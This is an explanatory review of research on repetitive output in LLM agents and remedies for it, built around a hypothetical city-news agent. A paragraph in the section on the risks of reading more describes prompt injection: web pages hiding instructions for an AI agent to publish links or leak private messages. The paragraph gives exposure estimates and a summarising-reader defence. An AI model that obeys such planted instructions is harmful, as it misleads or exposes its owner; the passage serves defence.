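Zhang and colleagues proposed changing the prompt to counter the effects of typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for five responses and a probability for each. The prompt also tells the model to sample from the full range of possible responses, or only from those with a probability below 10%. A program can then use all five responses or pick one. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, and they are not the ones it computes while generating text.

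The idea is that a post-trained model gives the most typical answer to whatever it is asked. A request for one joke would therefore produce a well-known joke, while a request for a range of jokes would produce a varied list. When the researchers asked directly for the name of a US state, the answer was California 95% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a probability for each state, the numbers were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text.

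The table gives the average diversity of 30 answers per prompt, measured by embedding distance as a percentage.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for five answers without probabilities achieved between 59% and 89% of the full gain from Verbalized Sampling, so much of the benefit comes from the list. The probabilities made more difference in human ratings, at least for stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the diversity of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling.

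Verbalized Sampling also recovered some of the variety that a model had lost in training. The base model behind Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 45.4% for diversity on the poem task. After preference training, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. The standard version lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but a version that asked the model to think first avoided this in larger ones.

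Later results for Verbalized Sampling conflict. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, it reduced the number of distinct answers out of 20 on NoveltyBench from 15.3 to 9.8 for GPT-5-mini, from 17.9 to 11.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 14.5 to 9.7 for Mistral-Large-3. It made no difference for Qwen3-4B. The judge rated poems as more varied for all four models but debate arguments as less varied for three. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues got a much better result on the same benchmark with five answers per prompt. All five were distinct for 85% of prompts with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 15% for ordinary requests to GPT-5.1 and 82% for human answers.

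The number of answers may explain much of this conflict. Within one list, a model can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are in its context. A program that needs 20 or 30 answers has to send the same prompt several times, and each new list may repeat the last one. Such repetition barely lowers the mean embedding distance. If six lists contained the same five unrelated jokes, the 30 answers would include only five different ones, yet their mean pairwise distance would be 0.83. This can't be the whole explanation, since embedding distance also fell for GPT-5-mini on NoveltyBench, from 0.41 to 0.36.

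For an agent that publishes once a day, the method may therefore produce varied ideas within a day but the same five ideas every morning. It also uses about five times as many output tokens if the agent writes five full posts and discards four. Listing five one-sentence arguments and developing one of them would use far fewer.

*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) tested an even simpler instruction, which told models to make each response stand out from others that the same task might produce. The tasks were writing stories, writing slogans and listing unusual uses for objects, with 150 responses per prompt. The instruction raised embedding distance by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Automatic quality scores also rose, and the instruction used only 1.1 times as many tokens. Combining it with a planning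 step, in which the model proposed five broad directions and then wrote 30 responses for each, gave the best balance of diversity, quality and token use.

### Forcing an unusual beginning

Luo and colleagues wanted a model to keep producing new ideas over hundreds of requests, for example for a historian looking for a neglected research topic. Their method, Recoding-Decoding, puts random material into the answer itself as well as the prompt:

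1. A program adds a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" to the start of the prompt, choosing the noun at random from 2,000 common ones.
2. It picks the first three letters of a common word and places them where the next sentence should begin.
3. The model completes the sentence.
4. The program adds the sentence to the answer and repeats the process with a new noun and new letters.

When a model is asked for a topic in world history, the random word "FOOD" and the required opening letters "Pas" might lead it to pasta and the Silk Road, while "SKY" and "Tib" might lead it to Tibetan sky burials. In earlier experiments, random words in the prompt alone had little effect on capable models, probably because a model can ignore them more easily than three letters that its next sentence has to start with.

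The researchers asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields 1,000 times. Ordinary requests produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. Recoding-Decoding produced 1,307, and about 98% of its answers were relevant. In a wider test on 50 brainstorming topics, Recoding-Decoding covered nearly all the groups of ideas that ordinary requests produced, while ordinary requests covered only 30% to 40% of the groups that Recoding-Decoding produced.

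The method works through ordinary chat interfaces, although it works better through interfaces that let a program continue a text directly. A step that repairs grammar doubles the number of tokens. The researchers left out fact-checking because it tended to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones, but leaving it out would be a serious drawback for an agent that writes about the news. They also leave users to judge which ideas are useful. A post that begins with an unusual word can still reach a familiar conclusion, such as a lesson about maintenance.

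### The past as a model and as a list to avoid

An agent's old posts can cause repetition or help prevent it, depending on how they enter the context. If the memory system copies the bridge post in full, without comment, the model can reuse its phrases, structure and conclusion. The same post can help prevent repetition if the context instead includes the line "already argued: people overlook maintenance" and an instruction to choose a different argument.

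*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example of harmful imitation. A shopping agent had stored a procedure for turning pages until a suitable item appeared. The procedure never defined "suitable", so agents that followed it had no signal to stop. Deleting the procedure led to more successful purchases in fewer steps, although GPT-5.4-mini still succeeded in only 14 of 50 attempts. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes another case, in which agents stored a failed approach word for word, retrieved it later because it looked relevant, and tried it again.

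Wang and colleagues built an agent that discards its rules after each task. It can use the same store of records to extract steps to imitate from past successes or warnings from past failures. It can also draw up a general plan or read the records as they are. A program chooses among these options based on which has worked best on similar tasks.

The simplest way to help a writing agent avoid repetition is to give it a list of topics it has already covered. Alien Brain Trust's *Building in Public* describes a small company's agent that drafted nearly the same blog post about AI security three weeks in a row. Its software checked only whether a date already had a post, and it had no access to drafts awaiting approval. The company gave the agent the titles from the past four weeks, including unapproved drafts, under the heading "DO NOT REPEAT". It also replaced each broad topic with five narrower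 ones that rotated weekly. The repair took about two hours, but the account does not cover how the agent performed afterward.

A list of titles would help the city agent less, because "Bridge inspection", "late trams" and "library opening" are different topics even though the posts share a lesson. The log would have to record each post's argument to show the repetition. *BEAGLE* (2026), an agent that imitates a student, has a similar limitation. It is given its last three outputs and told not to repeat them verbatim, so it can still paraphrase them.

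Even a complete log helps only if the model acts on it. The leading models on NoveltyBench did, and came close to human variety, but Kong and colleagues' agents kept narrowing their output when told to treat their memory as a blacklist. *G2* (2025) describes a method that shows the model its earlier answers, asks for a new approach and adjusts the token probabilities accordingly. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-4B on NoveltyBench, the number of distinct answers fell from 11.0 to 5.5 out of 20, possibly because a weak model copies the text it should avoid. A short description of each old argument gives the model less to copy than the full posts.

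Agents that take actions instead of writing also repeat themselves. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that agents kept repeating actions even when summaries recorded what they had done. Training with a penalty for repeated actions cut Qwen3-8B's share of loops in a coding environment from 57.3% to 15.0%, and the paper's own training method cut it to 6.1%.

An owner who cannot retrain the model can have a program enforce the list. The program compares the argument of each draft with those in the log and asks for a new draft if they are too similar. If p is the chance that a draft repeats an old argument, then:

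average number of drafts = 1/(1 − p)

If the filter rejects 60% of drafts (p = 0.6), the agent needs an average of 2.5 drafts per post, and at p = 0.95 it needs 20. The most repetitive models therefore need the most drafts, though telling the model why its last draft failed may reduce the number. If log entries never expire, the filter will eventually exclude good subjects too, so the owner has to decide when the agent may return to a subject.

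Some agents write a reflection after each failed attempt and read it before trying again. If the reflections all make the same point, every new attempt starts from nearly the same context. *Enhancing Language Model Agents using Diversity of Thoughts* (Lingam, Tehrani and colleagues, 2025) reduces this redundancy and adds a memory of solved tasks. The combination improved success on programming problems by up to 10%. Adding only the varied reflections to another problem-solving method improved its results on a number puzzle, the Game of 24, by 13%. A program can check the answers to these problems, so an agent knows when a new approach has worked, but an agent writing a blog post gets no such signal.

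### Changing the model

Training can change the model's probabilities themselves. Ordinary preference training teaches a model to prefer the best answer to a prompt over the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses the pair to favor answers that are unusual as well as good. The method generates many answers, scores them, and sets aside a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. It then trains the model to prefer the rarest answer in the high-scoring group over the most common answer in the low-scoring group.

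When asked for random characters, Llama 3.1 8B named more than 10% of them Astrid. Changing the temperature greatly reduced the quality of the output. The new method made characters' names, birthplaces and jobs up to 45.6% more varied than ordinary preference training did. In story tests, variety increased by 74.6%, with similar quality.

Slocum and colleagues change the objective. Their Soft Preference Learning splits the KL penalty into its bonus for variety (entropy) and its pull toward the reference model's favored answers (cross-entropy), and gives each its own weight:

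objective = average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

When α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. Raising α alone increases variety without pulling the model harder toward the reference answers. In the earlier case where 80% of raters preferred one of two answers, the trained model's odds of giving that answer are about 1,000,000 to 1 when α is 0.1, about 1,000 to 1 when α is 0.2, and 4 to 1 when α is 1.

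Raising α resembles raising the temperature, but it applies to whole texts instead of single tokens. It keeps texts in the same order of likelihood, which ordinary temperature does not guarantee. With α at twice β, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote varied stories about doctors with far less garbled text than at a temperature of 1.4. Quality still declined at higher values of α, so the researchers recommend a middle value.

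The fine-tuning that Skobelev and colleagues tested keeps the standard objective and changes only the data. To explain why too few examples can leave a model either narrower or more varied than people, they split the average collision ratio into parts:

average R = 1 + [variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) × b(y)] / Σ p(y)²

Here p is the human distribution and b is the model's average error for each answer. Variance measures how much separately trained copies differ. The first two terms in the brackets can only make the model narrower than people, but the third can be negative. If people's lessons from the tram story have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and every trained copy gives each lesson 0.25, the ratio is 0.83, so the model's answers are more varied than people's. The results for survey answers and programs may not carry over to essays.

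Other methods also require access to the model's weights. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers of a post-trained model, which increased variety even when Verbalized Sampling was already in use. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that users can adjust how varied its output is.

An owner without access to the weights can still switch models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on requests from real users, scoring each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The best single model scored 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model for each request scored 26.3%, achieving about a quarter of the possible gain.

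### The risks of reading more

Reading fifty 1,000-token articles a day instead of five raises an agent's daily reading from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. The owner pays for all 50,000, even if only two or three articles influence the post. A longer history can also make an agent less accurate. In *Let Them Sleep*, baseline accuracy fell from about 70% to about 58% as conversations passed 100 turns, partly because outdated notes were still given full weight.

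More sources also bring more errors, and varied posts are worth little if some repeat rumors. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models often copied false records, even about facts they knew well. An agent that moves from city news to botany or foreign courts will read about many subjects its owner can't check.

Web pages can also contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A page might include hidden instructions for any AI agent to publish a link or reveal private messages, and a model may follow them because it receives the page and its owner's instructions in the same context. If each feed had a 1-in-1,000 chance of carrying such text on any day, the chance of at least one exposure in six weeks would be 19% with five feeds and 88% with fifty. The owner can limit the damage by having a separate model without publishing tools read the pages and pass on only summaries,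 though a summary can still include a hostile instruction.

The table compares broader input with the other remedies. Posts an agent already stored may keep influencing it after any of these remedies stops.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Does the effect last? | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader input | Narrow sources, perhaps the agent's past | Only through stored material | More tokens, errors and hostile text | Short experiments and associations; no randomized trial over weeks |
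| Higher temperature | Training, mainly its effect on wording | No | Garbled text | Good evidence that gains in meaning are limited |
| Verbalized Sampling | Training | No | Up to five times the output | Large early gains, conflicting later tests |
| Recoding-Decoding | Training | No | Twice the tokens, unchecked facts | Large gains, from one research group |
| Lists of past arguments | The agent's past | No | Upkeep and rejected drafts | Good for single sessions with strong models, anecdotal over weeks |
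| Varied reflections | The agent's past | No | Extra model calls | Better problem-solving, untested on essays |
| Diversity-preserving training | Training | Yes, in the weights | Training, data and access to weights | Controlled tests on small models, none in agents running for weeks |

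## Does new input remove the cause or cover it?

Suppose the city agent's posts become more varied after its owner replaces the five feeds with fifty. The owner still can't tell whether the agent has lost its habit or the new reading is only covering it.

A remedy removes a cause of repetition if the agent's output stays varied after the remedy stops, or when the agent's input is fixed. It compensates for the cause if the output stays varied only while new input arrives. It masks the cause if the diversity score rises only because the topic changed.

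If the owner goes back to the five feeds and the posts keep making different arguments, the fifty feeds removed the cause. If the posts return to the lesson about maintenance within a few weeks, the fifty feeds were compensating for the cause. If the posts about roses and court cases were lessons about maintenance all along, the new subjects masked the problem. Compensation raises realized diversity but does not change residual diversity.

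### When compensation is enough

Many owners only need new input to compensate for the cause of repetition, not remove it. Feeds are cheap and arrive every morning, and readers don't care whether an agent would still be interesting without them. A human columnist who stopped reading would probably become repetitive too. Kong and colleagues recommend compensating in this way, by continuously renewing groups of agents with new data and perspectives. However, the outside text in their own experiment had only a brief effect.

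However, compensation fails when the supply of ideas narrows, as it does when feeds close or fill up with rewrites of each other. The agent described earlier, which follows its reading for half its posts, produces the equivalent of about seven different ideas when its articles contain sixteen. If the articles contain only four, its output falls to the equivalent of about three, even though the agent hasn't changed.

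Compensation also does little to diversify a group of agents that share their sources, because the more closely they follow those sources, the more alike they become. If a hundred agents each followed the same daily article exactly, each agent's output would vary over a month, but on any given day all hundred would make the same argument.

### Did post-training erase variety or suppress it?

How well new input can compensate for training depends on whether post-training suppressed the lost variety or erased it. If it suppressed the variety, the model rarely gives the alternative answers unprompted but still gives them when the context calls for them. A hint such as "consider who pays for the delay" might be enough to get the city agent to write about cost. If post-training erased the variety, the hint would fail, and the agent would need an article that makes the argument about cost. These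 are matters of degree, since an answer can become harder to elicit without becoming impossible.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that post-training loses little of value. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 434 controversial questions and 50 other open-ended ones, drawing five answers to each question before post-training and five after. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the answers also grew from 37 words to 412, and far more of them presented both sides, whereas the model usually answered yes or no before post-training.

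Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. GPT-4 tended to rate information as unhelpful when it appeared in the base model's answer but not in the post-trained one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small model specifically to give several perspectives in one answer.

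A person who asks one question may well prefer a long, two-sided answer, but an agent that posts every day benefits less from this format, because forty balanced essays with the same points on each side are still repetitive.

Lake and colleagues also got the base model to imitate the post-trained one by showing it example answers and a summary of the answer to imitate. On the open-ended questions, its closest attempts resembled the post-trained answers almost as much as those answers resembled each other. This suggests that post-training adds few abilities the base model lacked, though the summaries supplied much of the content. The result does not show whether a post-trained model can still do everything its base model could, which is what matters to an agent's owner.

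Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training also removes good alternatives on some tasks, and they conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining. If that held for every method, a broader diet could not counter the effects of training. But their experiment only switched off the model's written reasoning and gave it no new material. Switching off the reasoning still made stories slightly more varied, recovering about a seventh of the lost embedding distance. Verbalized Sampling, which changes only the prompt, has recovered more in another model. The context may therefore be able to compensate for the narrowing even if it is in the weights.

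Some of the lost variety seems hard to recover with prompts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on story writing. Asking the post-trained models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one context, made the stories more varied but never as varied as the base models'.

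Springer and colleagues then trained their own small models to write a few tags before each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. During post-training, they excluded nearly all the tags from the training signal so that the model's choice of tags would stay as broad as after pretraining. The table shows the average entropy of story features for the largest model, which has 2.5 billion parameters.

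| Model | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Standard base model | 8.56 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 6.88 |
| After fine-tuning that protected the tags | 8.30 |
| Same protected model, writing without tags | 7.01 |

The protected model kept most of its variety, but this showed in its output only when the tags were in its context. Without them, its output was barely more varied than the ordinary model's. The researchers designed the training to preserve this variety, so the result doesn't show how much remains after ordinary post-training.

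*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) looked for suppressed variety in an ordinary post-trained model. It studied whether advice comforts people, challenges them or gives practical help. Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, human replies used the equivalent of 3.87 of five possible approaches, while three leading models used 1.01 to 1.45 and mostly offered reassurance.

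The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Olmo 3's Instruct model just before it replied. The classifier identified the fitting approach 65.4% of the time, but the model's replies took that approach only 30.8% of the time. This suggests the model had information it didn't use. But a classifier using only the input embeddings reached 59.9%, so much of that information was already in the question.

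A change of context had a clearer effect. The researchers measured how often at least one of six replies constructively challenged a person when the situation called for it. Guidance based on a human reply raised this from about 8% of cases to 22% or 23%, depending on the form of the guidance. Explicit guidance therefore produced some of the variety, but in most cases it still didn't lead to a constructive challenge.

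More variety did not always make the replies better. Training the model to imitate human replies restored a human level of variety, but experienced advice-givers ranked the original model higher about three times out of four. The imitation models were often cynical when they challenged someone and often agreed uncritically when they offered support.

### Default collapse and the loss of steerability

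A broader diet can compensate only if context can override the model's usual answer. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues call this in-context steerability in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025). They compared base and instruction-tuned models on tasks such as predicting one person's opinions from that person's earlier answers. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The tuned models could still use examples to retrieve what they had learned, but were worse at departing from it. A different training method, using data from many people and random processes, mostly preserved the base models' steerability.

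Released models differ from their base models in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports a controlled version that used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. The questions cover six such contrasts, including individualism versus collectivism. For each contrast, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side and tested it on questions left out of its training, including all those about work and family.

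Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on a single perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. Steerability loss means that explicit instructions to take another perspective become less effective. A model could have a narrow default and still follow such instructions perfectly.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over twelve training runs. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to take either side, and as recognized only if the model could identify which answer matched each side. A model judge scored the free-text answers.

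| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default (4 is balanced, 7 is the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steerability (7 is full compliance) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One-sided training nearly eliminated steerability on multiple-choice questions but reduced it much less in free text. When the researchers told the trained models to argue for the opposite side, compliance fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above the balanced score of 4. Free text is closer to what the city agent writes, so that result is more relevant to it. But an article about a shopkeeper's objection is a weaker prompt than an explicit order to take the shopkeeper's side, and the study didn't test articles.

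Stronger training made the model less steerable. When the researchers applied direct preference optimization to GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest. A broader diet could help most with models like the weakly trained one, which have a narrow default but still respond to context. Disagreement among raters gave limited protection. With RLHF at the highest pressure, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side 93% of the time when a quarter of the preference labels opposed it, and 70% of the time when 45% did.

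Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models were unable to follow the instructions or were refusing to. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognize which answer matched the requested view, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The researchers then trained the collapsed models only to match answers to views. After a few updates, the models could be steered again, though their default answers mostly stayed the same.

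The quick recovery suggests that the first round of training suppressed the ability rather than erasing it. But the recovery required more training, so an owner who can't change the weights would have found the opposite answers almost as hard to get as if they had been erased. The recognition and steering prompts also had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery, and each configuration ran only once. Commercial post-training combines many goals, so its effects are probably less extreme than those of training toward one side.

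The researchers also propose a remedy, stance-distribution matching, which adds a penalty when the mix of perspectives strays from a target the developer has chosen. For one prompt, the best compromise is:

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α

Here p_RLHF(s) is how often a model trained with ordinary RLHF would express perspective s, q(s) is the target, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If that model would express one perspective 99% of the time and the target is an even split, an α of 0.5 raises the other perspective from 1% to about 9%. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of perspectives closer to its target while the model learned to favor one side of a different contrast.

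In practice, the method pools answers across many prompts. A model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on trams and the other on libraries. Its posts would look balanced overall, but repeated drafts about trams would all take the same side.

### Four tests

An owner can withdraw the fifty feeds to test whether they removed the cause of the repetition or covered it. After six weeks, the owner returns the agent to the original five feeds and keeps checking whether the arguments in its posts vary. Because the agent's memory still holds six weeks of varied posts, the owner should also run a second copy on the original feeds, with its memory restored to what it was before the change. If only the copy with the newer memory stays varied, the stored posts are sustaining the effect.

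The owner tests whether the agent has more than one response to an article by having it respond to that article several times, each time from the same saved memory. The owner runs this test once before the feeds change and once after.

The owner can test how much of the variety comes from the sources by giving two agents with different histories the same sources, then different ones. If the agents make the same arguments only when they share sources, the variety comes from the sources. If they make the same arguments in both cases, the similarity is more likely to come from a shared model or shared instructions.

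The remaining test uses the same set-aside articles before and after the change, so the topic stays constant, and a judge counts the different claims made about each article. Only this one of the four tests directly detects masking.

| Test | Cause removed | Cause compensated for | Cause masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the new sources | Arguments stay varied | The old argument returns | The old argument never left |
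| Sample repeatedly on one source | More arguments than before | As few as before | As few as before |
| Give two agents the same diet | They still differ | They make the same varied arguments | Each keeps its usual argument |
| Compare claims on one topic | More claims, even without new reading | More claims while new reading arrives | No more claims than before |

### A two-by-two experiment

These tests show how a remedy works but don't always identify the cause of the repetition. To find the cause, the owner could vary both the agent's sources and its access to its earlier posts in one experiment. The owner would run many copies of the city agent for six weeks, half with narrow sources and half with broad ones. In each half, only some copies could retrieve their own earlier posts. Every copy would then write about the same twenty articles, with that day's reading also in its context,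 and a judge would estimate the effective number of different arguments.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose human columnists make the equivalent of 16 different arguments about the twenty articles, and the agents average:

| Sources | Own past included | Own past excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 5 |
| Broad | 6 | 12 |

Broad sources add 3 arguments when the agent sees its past and 7 when it doesn't, so seeing its past blocks 4 of the 7 arguments that broader reading could have added. An owner who changed only the feeds would see a rise from 3 to 6 and might underestimate the value of the new material. The proportional difference is smaller, because broad sources double the number of arguments with the past and multiply it by 2.4 without it. The remaining gap between 12 and 16 could come from training or the agent's instructions.

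Simpler patterns, also invented, would point to a single cause.

| Main cause | Narrow, with past | Narrow, without past | Broad, with past | Broad, without past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that new reading can't offset | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The agent's own past | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Narrow sources | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

If excluding the past lowered the number, memory would be helping the agent avoid repetition.

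The results that point to narrow sources could also come from a model that training has narrowed but that follows its reading closely. To distinguish the two, the owner could have the agent write ten posts about one article, without access to its past posts, and ask ten columnists to write about the same article. If the agent makes one argument and the columnists make seven, training has probably narrowed the model and the broad feeds are compensating. If the agent's posts are about as varied as the columnists', narrow sources were more likely the constraint.

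### Applying the definitions to the three causes

When narrow sources are the cause, the definitions class fifty new feeds as compensation even though they address the problem directly, because the variety disappears when the feeds do. Nothing else in the agent needs repair, so the owner only has to maintain the feeds. A program that regularly looks for independent sources would come closer to removing the cause, since the variety could then survive the loss of any particular feed.

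When the agent's past posts cause the repetition, broad feeds can either remove the cause or only compensate for it, depending on how long they run. In the earlier example of an agent that retrieves five random posts, a theme tends to grow if it fills more than half of the memory and shrink if it fills less. Suppose 80% of the memory is about maintenance when the broad feeds begin. If the owner withdraws them when that share has fallen to 60%, the theme tends to grow back, but if the owner waits until it is 40%, the theme tends to keep shrinking, which would mean the feeds had removed the cause. An agent that retrieves the most similar posts might behave differently, and a model that tends to write about maintenance anyway could start the cycle again.

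Reading doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't remove a cause that lies in training. New input can only compensate for it, and the studies of steerability suggest that strong post-training may make a model less responsive to context while also narrowing its default output. So the models that most need varied input could be the ones that benefit least from it. If the city agent reads the shopkeeper's objection to the new tram line and still writes about maintenance, the owner may need a different prompt or model more than another feed.
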